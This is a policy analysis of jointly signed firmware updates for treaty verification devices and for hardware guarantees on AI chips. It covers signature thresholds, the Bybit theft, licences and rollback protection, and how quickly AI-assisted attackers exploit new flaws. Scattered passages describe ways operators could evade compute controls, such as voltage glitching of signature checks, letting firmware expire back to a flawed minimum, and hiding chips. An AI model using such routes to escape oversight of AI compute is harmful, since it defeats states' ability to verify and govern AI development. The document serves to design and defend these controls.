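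The signers of a shared monitor's firmware could likewise use an emergency power for more than security patches, for example to switch off a measurement that one side disliked. A narrower power might be enough. Elem and Talmon studied 705 thefts and other exploits and found that measures aimed at single accounts or features contained the damage as well as measures that stopped whole programs or networks, and were slightly faster at the median. The council at ENS, a service that gives blockchain addresses readable names, has a 4-of-8 rule and can only cancel malicious proposals. A similar body for the monitor could stop a suspicious update but could not install a needed one.

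Governments can still pressure signers who are independent of both rivals. After the April freeze, Gerstein, a lawyer for people holding American court judgments against North Korea, served a restraining notice on the Arbitrum DAO with a New York court's permission. Arbitrum Foundation later reported that the court had allowed the token holders to vote on the money and transfer it, on condition that the notice still applied to the money once the recipient held it. This pressure was lawful and public, but a state could also pressure a neutral signer in secret.

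### How many signatures two rivals need

Suppose A and B each appoint b signers for the monitor, and neutral states appoint m more. A's and B's signers follow their own state's orders, and either state might also capture up to c of the neutral signers through bribery, threats or deception. An update needs k signatures.

B can force a bad update through if its own signers and the captured neutrals are enough, so to prevent this k must be greater than b + c. B can block a good update if too few signers remain when its own refuse. The others number b + m, so k must be at most b + m. Both conditions together are:

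b + c < k ≤ b + m

Some value of k satisfies this only if c is smaller than m, so at least one neutral must stay independent. With five signers from each state and three neutrals, one of whom might be captured, the rule could be 7 of 13 or 8 of 13.

The second condition is too generous, though, because it assumes that a neutral under B's control would still sign a good update. If that neutral also refuses, only b + m − c signers remain, and the upper limit falls from 8 to 7:

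| Signatures needed (of 13) | Can B force an update? | Can B block one? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes, alone | No |
| 6 | With one neutral | No |
| 7 | No | No |
| 8 | No | With one neutral |
| 9 | No | Yes, alone |

Only a 7-of-13 threshold withstands both uses of a captured neutral. In general, the stricter condition b + c < k ≤ b + m − c requires m > 2c, so a majority of the neutrals must remain independent.

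Without neutrals, m and c are both zero, and k would have to be both greater than b and no greater than b, which is impossible. With five signers each, A and B face the same choice as with one each. A threshold of five or fewer protects neither, and six or more gives both a veto. Open Skies uses the veto, and Arbitrum avoids the problem because its council members don't belong to two opposed camps.

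Honest signers can also be absent. If B refuses a good update under the 7-of-13 rule, seven of the other eight signers must approve it, so two absences among them would block it. If each signer could be reached nine times out of ten, independently of the others, at least seven of the eight would be available only about 81 per cent of the time. Drills, such as Arbitrum's practice sessions, and substitute signers matter more when one side is certain to refuse.

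The rule would also let A's five signers and two neutrals approve a version that B believes would leak its warhead secrets. As the host, B would probably refuse to let anyone install it, so B would in effect still have a veto. B could accept being outvoted only if it trusted the neutrals to read the code as carefully as its own engineers would. Few neutral states have people who understand both warhead measurements and firmware, and a neutral that signs whatever one side recommends counts as captured even if nobody has bribed or threatened it.

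### What Bybit's signers saw

Threshold signing relies on signers knowing what they are signing. On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion because its signers did not know what they were approving. Bybit kept the money in an Ethereum wallet that needed signatures from several people, who prepared and approved transfers through a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}.

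*RiskTagger* (2025) reconstructs the attack on Bybit. On 19 February the thieves altered the code of the Safe{Wallet} website and deployed malicious contracts. Two days later, when Bybit's signers went to approve a normal transfer, the altered page gave them a different transaction to sign. That transaction replaced the wallet's program with one the thieves had written, and they used a hidden function in it to take about 401,000 units of Ethereum's currency, along with related tokens. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

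The thieves got in through one developer's computer at the wallet provider. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) notes that they did not break the cryptography. The signatures were genuine, and the blockchain carried out a valid transaction. In effect, several people had jointly approved a malicious software update while their screens showed a payment.

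*Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) blames, among other things, the lack of any independent check on what a transaction would do before people approved it. More signatures would not have helped if every signer had used the same website. Syed and colleagues therefore require at least one honest signer who checks independently in every group large enough to approve. With a threshold of k among n signers, fewer than k may depend on any one tool, so at least n − k + 1 must check some other way. That is four members in a 9-of-12 council and seven in the 7-of-13 scheme, so A's signers, B's signers and the neutrals should not all look at updates through the same program.

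Syed and colleagues propose a payment system in which a separate service records what the customer confirmed, and each signer's software decodes the exact transaction and compares it with that record. In a small model without real payments or blockchains, the system rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. Because the check relies on the service's record, bad requests passed when the researchers let an attacker control that service as well, although a separate spending limit still capped the loss.

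Each state can check a monitor update against the hash of its own reproducible build. The device that holds A's signing key displays the hash of the update it is about to sign, and the signer compares it with the hash from A's build. An altered website or file server could still send a false update, but the update's hash would not match. The signing device must be simple enough for A to trust its display, and B's signers need their own devices for the same reason.

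The comparison has to cover the whole hash, usually 64 characters long, but people tend to check only the beginning and the end. An attacker who needs to match only the first four and last four characters has to try about 4.3 billion variants of a malicious binary, which an ordinary computer can do in under an hour.

Syed and colleagues also keep payments and changes to a wallet's program on separate approval routes, so that a signature for one can't authorize the other. Bybit's signers thought they were approving a payment, but their signatures were also valid for replacing the program. The monitor would need the same separation between routine orders, such as setting its clock, and new firmware. Otherwise A's officer might approve what looked like a clock correction but replaced the program counting the warheads.

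## Proposals for AI chips whose rules change only by joint signature

A warhead monitor does one narrow job and its rules rarely need to change, but rules for artificial intelligence would need to change often because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), that could follow such changes without any one state controlling it. A *guarantee processor* sits beside an AI chip, monitors the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. A *secure enclosure* protects both from tampering. Depending on the design, the enclosure either preserves visible traces of an attempt or permanently disables the chip.

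Suppose A and B agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Neither wants to show the other its models or data. The guarantee processors on B's chips could add up the operations and sign a statement that the total stayed within the limit, and A would learn nothing else. A stricter version would stop the chips at the limit. Either way, A and B must still agree on who may change the processors' firmware.

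### Counting the signatures

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, gives pseudocode for a short function that a guarantee processor could run whenever someone offers it new firmware. The function takes the firmware binary, a list of signatures with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k.

1. Compute the hash of the binary.
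2. Start an empty list of valid signers.
3. Take the next signature. If the table doesn't contain the signer's name, skip it.
4. If the list of valid signers already contains the name, skip it.
5. Look up the signer's public key and check the signature against the hash. If it is genuine, add the name to the list.
6. If the list now has k names, accept the update and stop. Otherwise go back to step 3.
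7. If the signatures run out first, reject the update.

With a 3-of-5 rule and A, B, C, D and E in the table, a run might look like this:

| Signature offered | Result | Valid signers |
|---|---|---|
| A's, genuine | Counts | 1 |
| A's, a second time | Skipped as a duplicate | 1 |
| F's, genuine | Skipped, because F isn't in the table | 1 |
| B's, made for an older binary | Fails the check against the hash | 1 |
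| C's, genuine | Counts | 2 |
| D's, genuine | Counts, and the processor accepts the update | 3 |

The function records a name only after the signature passes the check, so an attacker can't shut A out by putting a forged signature in A's name at the top of the list. But the function recognises duplicates by name, not by key. If the table listed one public key under two names, whoever held the private key would count as two signers, so anyone reviewing a change to the table should check that all the keys differ.

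Nothing in the function looks at the version number, so Petrie and Aarne list rollback protection as a separate requirement for the processor.

A physical attack can also bypass the signature count. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common attack on start-up checks is to load altered firmware and disturb the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check can then wrongly succeed, however many signatures the rule requires. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check and compare the results.

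### Different thresholds for different updates

Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while changing a number in a parameter file, within a preset range, might require only a smaller majority. A and B's limit of 10^26 operations could be stored in such a file, with a permitted range from 10^25 to 10^27. Three of five signers could then change the limit within that range, while new firmware would need four signatures. Unlike a change to the AVNG's mass threshold, a change to this limit would leave the binary unchanged, and reviewers would have only one number to consider.

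The processor can also distinguish the two kinds of update without human judgement, by checking that only the parameter file has changed and that the new number is in range. Under American voting rules, a regulator makes that distinction.

An update may also change the table of signers or the value of k. The states would need this if one of them lost a private key or a new member joined, but some of them could also use it to take over the system. Under a uniform 3-of-5 rule, A, C and D could remove B and E from the table, and B and E could never block anything again. Requiring four signatures to change the table wouldn't help if three were still enough to replace the firmware, since the new firmware could come with a new table. To protect the table, every update that can alter the signature check would need the higher threshold.

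Quantum computers might also one day derive the private keys from the public keys stored in every device, which would let an attacker sign for all five states. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the signatures to withstand such attacks.

### Optional updates and expiring licences

If the device only reports, the states can publish a signed update and let operators install it when they like. Each report includes the version of the rules the processor applied, so a state can refuse to rely on reports made under an outdated version. An operator gains nothing by staying on version 7 if the other states accept only version 8.

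Rollback protection matters here too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report by the same two authors, describes how an operator without it could install version 8, report that it had done so, and quietly go back to version 7. With rollback protection, the remaining way to evade a stricter version is to delay installing it. A state could wait until its rivals had installed the new version and could no longer remove it, and so be the last one free of the new rule.

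If updates to a device that enforces rules are optional, an operator who dislikes a new rule will not install the update. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each chip require a *licence*, a signed message that lets it run for a limited time and specifies the lowest firmware version allowed. The processor stops the chip if the licence has expired or the firmware is older than that version.

Suppose the chips in B's data centre receive three-month licences on 1 March that name firmware version 7. On 2 March the signers approve version 8, which closes a loophole. The operator can ignore it until 1 June, when the next licence names version 8 and any chip still on version 7 stops. If the signers had approved version 8 on 31 May, the operator could have ignored it for only a day. If updates were approved at random times, the average delay would be about six weeks.

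Shorter licences reduce the delay but mean more work. If every chip needs its own licence, a data centre with 100,000 chips would handle 400,000 licences a year with quarterly renewal and 5.2 million with weekly renewal. Licences can arrive by any route, so the chips need no internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that carries data in one direction only, so that frequent licences could come in without letting secrets out.

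The processor also needs a clock that the operator can't change. If the clock counted the chip's working cycles instead of elapsed time, an operator could stretch the chip's allowance by leaving it switched off. A chip with a three-month allowance that ran half the time could stay on the old rules for six months. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to catch this.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a licence check that would be harder to remove. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control an essential operation. Each circuit would generate a random number and work only while it had a recent licence for that number, so nobody could reuse an old licence. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the operations they control. But each random number would have to reach the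 body that issues licences, so a one-way link would not be enough, and the host would have to check what else left the building with the numbers.

Whoever issues the licences can shut down the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the American research organisation RAND, suggests a way for the inspector to see the licences without gaining that power. A small, known group of the host's own chips would issue them, and the inspector would monitor all communication with that group. Any chip hidden elsewhere would then have to request a licence, which would expose it, or stop working. But the arrangement can't enforce a minimum version against the host's wishes, because the host decides what each licence contains.

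### Which states should sign

Aarne and Petrie propose starting with a small group of major states or blocs, each of which must sign every new version. Their public keys would go into the guarantee processor during assembly. Smaller states could form a bloc that holds one key.

The proposals favor unanimity because a majority could write rules that slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses. Adding signers makes such abuse harder but slows every decision. It also makes new restrictions harder to adopt, because each one needs the consent of the signer least worried about the danger, and a larger group is likely to include someone even less worried.

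The alternative is a vote in which some states have more votes than others and large companies perhaps have a few. Any major state would probably demand enough votes to block an update on its own. If an update needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1, one more than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give.

A single signer's veto becomes more dangerous if old versions expire. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each update includes its own expiry date, perhaps three months ahead, or one month for the first versions, when mistakes are most likely. If the signers can't agree on a successor in time, every chip stops. To prevent that, fewer signers, possibly just one, could extend the current version.

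Extensions open a way to cheat. Suppose A, B and C all sign version 8, which tightens the rules, and B secretly signs an extension of version 7 for a few of its own data centres. The chips there can't know that version 8 exists. Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies and find a weakness in each:

- A majority could have to approve each extension, so that B would need an accomplice. With three signers, though, any two could threaten to let the third's chips expire.
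- Chips could report their version to the other states. B could claim that some chips had got lost in transit and move them to a secret site.
- Each state could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting documents. Nobody has worked out the details.

The third remedy also works only if no other copy of the key exists. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves a state signed something, but proving that the state did not sign would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key.

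A public log like the one for Pixel phones would address secret extensions more directly. If chips accepted an extension only with proof that it was in the log, A and C could see B's extension of version 7.

### A minimum that nobody can repair

States that are not signers, or that expect to be outvoted, have reason to fear that the others will switch off their chips. Petrie and Aarne consider building in a minimum set of rules that no later update can revoke. A chip whose owner rejected a new rule would fall back on these rules and keep running at reduced performance.

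Aarne and Petrie compare such a minimum to a bill of rights. It might let small clusters of chips run anything, or permanently permit particular programs the signers had once approved. It would also make voting easier to accept, since a state that lost a vote would lose only some of its computing power. An expired version would do less damage, so the states might not need extensions. Choosing the level is difficult, because a generous minimum leaves later rules little to govern and a very strict one hardly differs from having none.

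The more serious difficulty, which Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, is that nobody can patch a security flaw in the minimum without the cooperation of the chips' users. Suppose the minimum allows clusters of up to 100 chips to do anything, and an engineer finds a way to make 10,000 chips look like 100 separate clusters. The states can fix the flaw in the ordinary firmware, but an operator can still exploit it by letting that firmware expire, which returns the chips to the flawed minimum. If the states kept the power to correct the minimum, they could also use it to tighten the rules, which the minimum was meant to prevent.

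Some minimums would be safer than others. A list of permitted programs, identified by their hashes, needs little code, so reviewers could examine all of it. Measuring a cluster's size depends on network equipment that changes every few years. Aarne and Petrie expect any such minimum to be very hard to build in early versions of the device.

Another option is a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. It needs no licences, because owners will want every update that gives them more freedom. But they would not want to install an update that closes a loophole, so flaws in the first version could stay open for as long as the chips last.

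### Leaving the agreement

If a state left an agreement enforced by AI chips, its chips would still block forbidden work because it couldn't change their firmware alone. When the United States and Russia left Open Skies, by contrast, each could use its own cameras however it liked. A state with the necessary factories could gradually escape the limits by making chips without guarantee processors, but the other states would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie add that the parties could spread chip production among themselves so that no state or bloc could make such chips on its own.

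A state might escape the rules faster if it found a flaw that disabled them on many chips at once. It could use the flaw on its own chips and refuse to sign the fix, while its rivals remained bound. It might even refuse to extend the current version, which would stop its rivals' chips from working. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

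They use a simple model to compare agreements that enforce rules with agreements that only report. Two states can keep to the agreement, which is worth 1 to each, or start a race to build the most powerful AI. Winning the race is worth W, and losing is worth nothing. With probability d, the race ends in a catastrophe that is also worth nothing to either state. If the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability p when there is no catastrophe, breaking it pays only when

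W × (1 − d) × p > 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, violating the agreement is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.74. If devices only report, the other side can abandon the rules as soon as it detects a violation, so p stays near one half and the agreement holds. If devices enforce the rules, the other side must first free its own chips from them, which gives the violator a longer lead and raises p.

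Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on reporting would probably be more stable, but this depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, p has to exceed only about 0.56, and even a short lead might be tempting. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which they admit may make breaking the agreement look less attractive than it is.

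A reporting agreement can rely on optional updates and needs no licences or permanent minimum. A state that withholds its signature does less harm, because the other states' chips keep running and no firmware rule restricts them.

### The manufacturer's key

The signature count ensures joint approval only if no one but the treaty states can sign. But AI chips that check their firmware at start-up normally run firmware signed by their manufacturer, which may belong to one side. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer might abuse its "usual authority to sign firmware updates".

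One proposed remedy is key revocation, a standard function that tells a device to stop accepting a particular key. Approval of updates could then pass from the manufacturer to the inspector. If A and B shared the device, its new table of accepted keys would need keys from both states. An AI chip module may contain parts from several manufacturers, each with its own firmware, and every part that could interfere with the rules would need the same change.

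Someone then has to confirm that the old key no longer works. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's firmware reports on itself during a start-up check, so malicious firmware might hide, as the backdoor in Thompson's compiler did. They suggest taking a random sample of chips apart, layer by layer, and scanning the memory that holds the first start-up program. Manufacturers often write that program permanently into the chip, so fixing a flaw there would mean replacing the chip. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

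An inspector also needs a trusted hash to compare with the one a chip reports. Baker and colleagues propose that, if the manufacturer's hash isn't reliable, the host and inspector produce a "gold" copy together by simulating a correct start-up on hardware that keeps both sides' information confidential.

With a separate guarantee processor, the states would not have to rely on the AI chip's manufacturer, because their keys go in at assembly, but they would have to supervise the assembly. Aarne and Petrie suggest observers from each bloc, random assignment of processors to testing sites, and extensive tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. For 100 compromised devices the probability is about 10 per cent, and Aarne and Petrie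 note that one compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

If the blocs can't agree on one processor, each could supply its own, and the device would lock whenever the two outputs differed. Every update would then need two implementations, and an error in either, accidental or deliberate, would lock the device. Petrie and Aarne also consider using three processors from different makers that decide by majority vote, which would let a device keep working when one is faulty.

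### What engineers have built

Some of the technology in these proposals is already in commercial use. Several chip companies have built or announced Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip processes it and lets the chip report which software it is running. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic to run safety tests without exposing confidential material.

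Cloud customers use these features against ordinary attackers, whereas a treaty device would have to withstand a state that keeps it in its own building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between the two as substantial but narrowing. Existing products also need frequent repair. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in such security features from Intel and AMD in 2024. A treaty device with a similar record would need a new joint approval about once a week, although a simpler design should need fewer.

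In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned one flexHEG prototype, which measures an AI chip's power consumption in fine detail. They wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027 and outlined a programme costing between $10 million and $100 million to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, an open-source processor, a way to record what each chip computes, and software to check those records against the rules. Adding the device to existing chips might take two to four years if the engineering went smoothly. Otherwise, it would have to wait until chip designers included it in new products.

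In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one version, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years. They expected most other verification methods to need years of research. Funding has been near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally. In July 2025 they wrote that many of the technologies in their study had "yet to be built or stress-tested".

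Even a finished design would cover only some of the world's chips at first. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that full flexHEGs would mainly go into new chips, while older ones would run for years with limited guarantees or none. A state that disliked an update could move forbidden work to its old chips, where no licence could stop it.

The United States is closer to adopting chip controls that it would run alone than controls that need joint signature. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, examines ways to locate exported chips in order to catch smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a bill that would require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" within a year of becoming law. The Commerce Department would choose whether the mechanism was software, firmware, hardware or physical inspection. In November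 2026 Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence budget law. If the department chose firmware, chips in other countries would depend on updates made under American law, and none of those countries would hold a signing key.

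## Fixing an urgent flaw when the other side must consent

The monitor at B's door accepts new firmware only with signatures from both A and B, so it would not depend on one state's law. Suppose an engineer finds a serious flaw after the monitor has run version 4 for two years. Writing the repair may take an afternoon, but installing it requires the consent of a rival that may prefer to leave the flaw in place.

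### Who gains from the flaw

A flaw that hides containers helps B. A benefits from a flaw that leaks warhead measurements, or one that inflates the count and gives A grounds for an accusation. A third state might also exploit a flaw to learn how B builds warheads, or to undermine the treaty by making the count jump at a bad moment. A and B both want to fix a flaw that a third state could exploit, unless one of them also benefits from it.

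Some flaws help anyone who can reach the device. If a malformed message lets the sender run code on the monitor, B could exploit the flaw at any time, while A's inspectors could do so only during visits.

The state harmed by a flaw has the most reason to report it, but the fix then needs the signature of the state that benefits from the flaw. Makers of ordinary software rarely face this problem because they and their customers both want the flaw fixed.

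### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins, measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw it repairs. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) reports 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021 and 2022, 5 in 2023 and −1 in 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates −7 days for 2025. A negative number means attacks began, on average, before the patch came out.

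Other firms count from a flaw's publication. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that the median time from publication to an entry on CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. The mean was 28.5 days, so some flaws take much longer. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that Rapid7 reported an average of three days for the third quarter of 2026.

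*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using. Governments sometimes demand faster repairs. In August 2026, CISA set a three-day deadline for one critical flaw, according to Pixee (2026).

These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, which Rapid7 puts at 0.8 per cent of those disclosed in 2025. A slow repair usually does no harm for a typical flaw in typical software. But the monitor is an unusual target because at least one state has a motive to attack it, plenty of time, and a copy of the source code. A and B should therefore plan for the short times.

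### What AI has changed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from that June, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an *exploit*, which is code that takes advantage of it. It estimates that the model is about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

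The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the rise may partly reflect increased searching. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

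Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures of flaws across all software doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers used 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that flaws found by AI are also more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

Attackers have so far gained less from AI than people searching for vulnerabilities have. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites research by the firm VulnCheck, and Pogorelec notes that only 8 per cent of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack. But some attacks using AI are fast. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investors' newsletter, describes one operator who directed a few hundred AI agents at print-management servers in August, four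 days after the flaws became public. The agents started with an empty workspace and made their first break-in in under four hours, using a cheap model whose weights anyone can download.

Both states have the monitor's source code, so both can search it with such models. The best time to do this is before they approve version 1, when each still wants to find what the other may have hidden. After that, the monitor should have few flaws left, because it is a small program that two hostile teams have already searched. Curl is probably the closest comparison. Later models may find more flaws, and A and B would each decide privately whether to disclose them.

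Finding flaws also takes less work than repairing them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects. Outside firms had examined 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, but the projects' maintainers had repaired only 97. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports Anthropic's view that checking, disclosing and patching are now the bottleneck. Every repair to the monitor also needs joint approval, so it would make sense to collect minor repairs into one routine update and reserve faster treatment for flaws that someone could use to cheat or spy.

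### Counting the exposed days

The *exposed period* is the time during which someone could be exploiting a flaw that the parties have not yet repaired:

exposed days = days to review + days to sign + days to install − days until exploitation

The count starts on the day one state hands the other a finished repair. If the result is negative, the repair arrived in time and the exposed period is zero.

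The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has timed such a procedure between rivals. By the ordinary route, B's engineers need 14 days to review the new version, the two governments need 7 to sign it, and an inspection team needs 10 to travel and load it. With exploitation after 5 days, the median Rapid7 found for 2025, the result is

14 + 7 + 10 − 5 = 26 days

By an emergency route, with reviewers on call and an installation team on standby, it is

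2 + 1 + 3 − 5 = 1 day

Three days to review and sign is plausible. Arbitrum's council needed about a day and a half for its Stylus repair, though its members were not each other's adversaries. Installing the update in three days may be harder, because someone has to enter a warhead store.

The result depends heavily on the last number:

| Days until exploitation | Ordinary route (31 days) | Emergency route (6 days) |
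|---|---|---|
| 5, the 2025 median from Rapid7 | 26 exposed days | 1 |
| 3, the average for the third quarter of 2026 | 28 | 3 |
| 0, exploitation starts at once | 31 | 6 |
| −7, Mandiant's estimate for 2025 | 38 | 13 |

The emergency route saves 25 days in every row but removes the exposure only if exploitation takes at least six days. In the last row, seven of the days of exposure had passed before anyone asked for a repair, and no approval procedure can shorten that delay.

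When the rival itself is the attacker, the third row applies, because A or B learns of the flaw from the request.

### Asking for consent gives the flaw away

Programmers usually handle a serious flaw under an *embargo*, meaning the few people who know about it keep quiet until the repair is ready. In 2019 Britain went further and withheld details of a flaw from Huawei until British networks were safe. Neither method works between A and B, because each must read the repair before signing it, and the repair reveals the flaw.

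If a state hid the repair among harmless changes, the other side's reviewers would still compare the old and new source code line by line, and AI models are good at this comparison. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines how AI is changing the use of flaws, and Greig reports a suggestion by Google's analysts that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and product versions than to look for unknown flaws. Disguising the repair would also lengthen the review, which defeats the purpose if the repair is urgent.

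Even a vague warning about a flaw can be enough for an attacker to exploit it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, had repaired a flaw that let visitors to a web server fetch files from outside its public folders. Willison (2026) relates that about ten minutes after Madhavapeddy shared the repair for discussion, the server received suspicious requests of this kind. Such requests are common, so the timing may have been partly a coincidence. Stronger evidence comes from tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, which reports that an AI model wrote a working exploit in under a minute from a loose description of the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that a rumour of a security issue now seems to be enough for attackers. So if A told B only that "there is a problem in the way the monitor reads its clock", B would have nearly everything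 it needed to exploit the problem.

This could lead a state to say nothing. Suppose B finds a leak in version 4, and a routine update due in a year will replace the faulty part anyway. If B stays silent, A may find the leak itself with probability q. If that happens on a random day of the year, A has on average about 182 days to use it. If B reports the leak, A certainly has it, but only for the E days that the repair takes. Reporting is the better choice for B when

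E < q × 182

With the six-day emergency route, B should report the leak if A's chance of finding it alone is above about 3 per cent. The threshold rises to 17 per cent with the 31-day route, and to 82 per cent if A holds back its signature for 150 days. The model is crude, since it assumes that A does equal damage every day, but it suggests that better AI makes honesty more attractive by raising q, A's chance of finding the leak alone, and that a slow or obstructive approval procedure can cancel that effect.

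Disclosing a flaw can do immediate damage that no repair can undo. Suppose the monitor leaks warhead data through the timing of its status light, and A's inspectors have legitimately filmed the light on every visit for two years. When B asks A to approve a fix, A learns how to read the old films.

A treaty could require each state to report any flaw it finds, but the duty would mainly bind the state that the flaw harms, which would probably report it anyway. A neutral team could search the approved source code with each new AI model and report its findings to both states within the same hour. Neither state could then be sure of keeping a flaw secret for long. Both states would have to trust the team not to share its findings with anyone else or tell one state early.

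### Sign quickly and review fully afterwards

Under an emergency route, the states would agree beforehand on whom to call, the time limits and the kinds of change allowed. The reviewers would read only the changed lines and any code that depends on them. Each state would confirm the binary with its own build, and both would sign it. A full review would follow within, say, 60 days, and the version would lapse if either state then rejected it.

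Such a review can miss what a patch adds, as when Huawei's repair for its broadband equipment switched off other protections. Allowing an emergency version only to remove or disable functions could reduce this risk, because reviewers can check those changes more easily than new code. This rule would allow a fix for a faulty display module, for example, but not for a mistake in the calculation that recognises plutonium.

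The lapse could also let a state that regretted its signature use the full review as a second chance to refuse. If the monitor then returned to version 4, the flaw would come back, so the monitor should stop instead.

Arbitrum's council and the American election regulator can each complete an emergency procedure without an opponent's consent. For a shared verification device, the emergency procedure only lets two willing states agree faster, and a state that wants the flaw to stay can still refuse.

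### A right to stop the device but not to change it

Either state could have the right to stop the monitor on its own, while any firmware change still needed both signatures. A switch under a seal is enough to stop the monitor, so stopping it needs no new code or review. This right would also resolve much of the disclosure problem, because a state could stop the monitor first and explain the flaw once its rival could no longer exploit it.

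If the device is stopped during a repair, the door must also be closed and sealed, as with an expiry date for old firmware, or B could cheat without needing any flaw. Nothing would then move through the door for the 6 or 31 days of the repair, when A otherwise couldn't rely on the count. B would want to keep that time short, so it would have a reason to sign even if the flaw had favoured it.

The incentive fails when the flaw favours A, which could keep B's store closed by withholding its signature. A treaty could put the burden of delay on the late party. If A had not signed after ten days, for instance, B could open the door, provided it invited A's inspectors to watch. A log would make it easy to establish when each party signed, but not whether a refusal was justified. The treaty should therefore also require written reasons for a refusal, which Open Skies did not.

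A could also stop the monitor repeatedly to disrupt B's work. A yearly allowance of stops would limit this, but a state that had used up its allowance would have no protection if a real flaw then appeared. There must also be a safety exception so that B can open the door in a fire.

### Going back to the last agreed version

Returning to version 3, which both states have already approved, would remove the flaw only if version 4 introduced it, and the flaw may be as old as version 1. Version 3 may also contain whatever problem led the states to write version 4. Rollback protection will also stop the monitor from loading version 3.

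The states could get round the last obstacle by reissuing version 3 as version 5, with only the version number changed in the source code. Each state would build it at home and confirm that the new binary differs from the old one only because of the version number. The review could take hours instead of weeks. Version 5 would still need two signatures, and the states would first have to decide which flaw was worse.

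The two states might also sign a very simple reserve version of the firmware in advance and lock it away for an emergency. It might record only that something passed the door and when, without measuring radiation. Both states could examine so little code thoroughly. But if nobody could ever update the reserve, any flaw in it would be permanent, as it would be in the permanent minimum rules proposed for AI chips.

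### Two monitors at the door

Giving each state its own monitor, which it could update alone, would remove the veto only in principle. A's monitor would still be in B's building, measuring B's warheads, so B would insist on checking every new version for leaks and could still block updates to the device A relies on. B could update its own monitor freely, but A would have no reason to trust it.

A better arrangement might be two jointly approved monitors with different hardware and code written by different teams. If one turns out to be flawed, the states can switch it off while the other keeps counting, so B doesn't have to close its store. A disagreement between the two counts would show that something was wrong. Both monitors could still share a flaw if they used the same software library, as many products do. A second monitor also doubles the number of reviews and gives B two devices that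 might leak information instead of one.

### Keeping the monitor off every network

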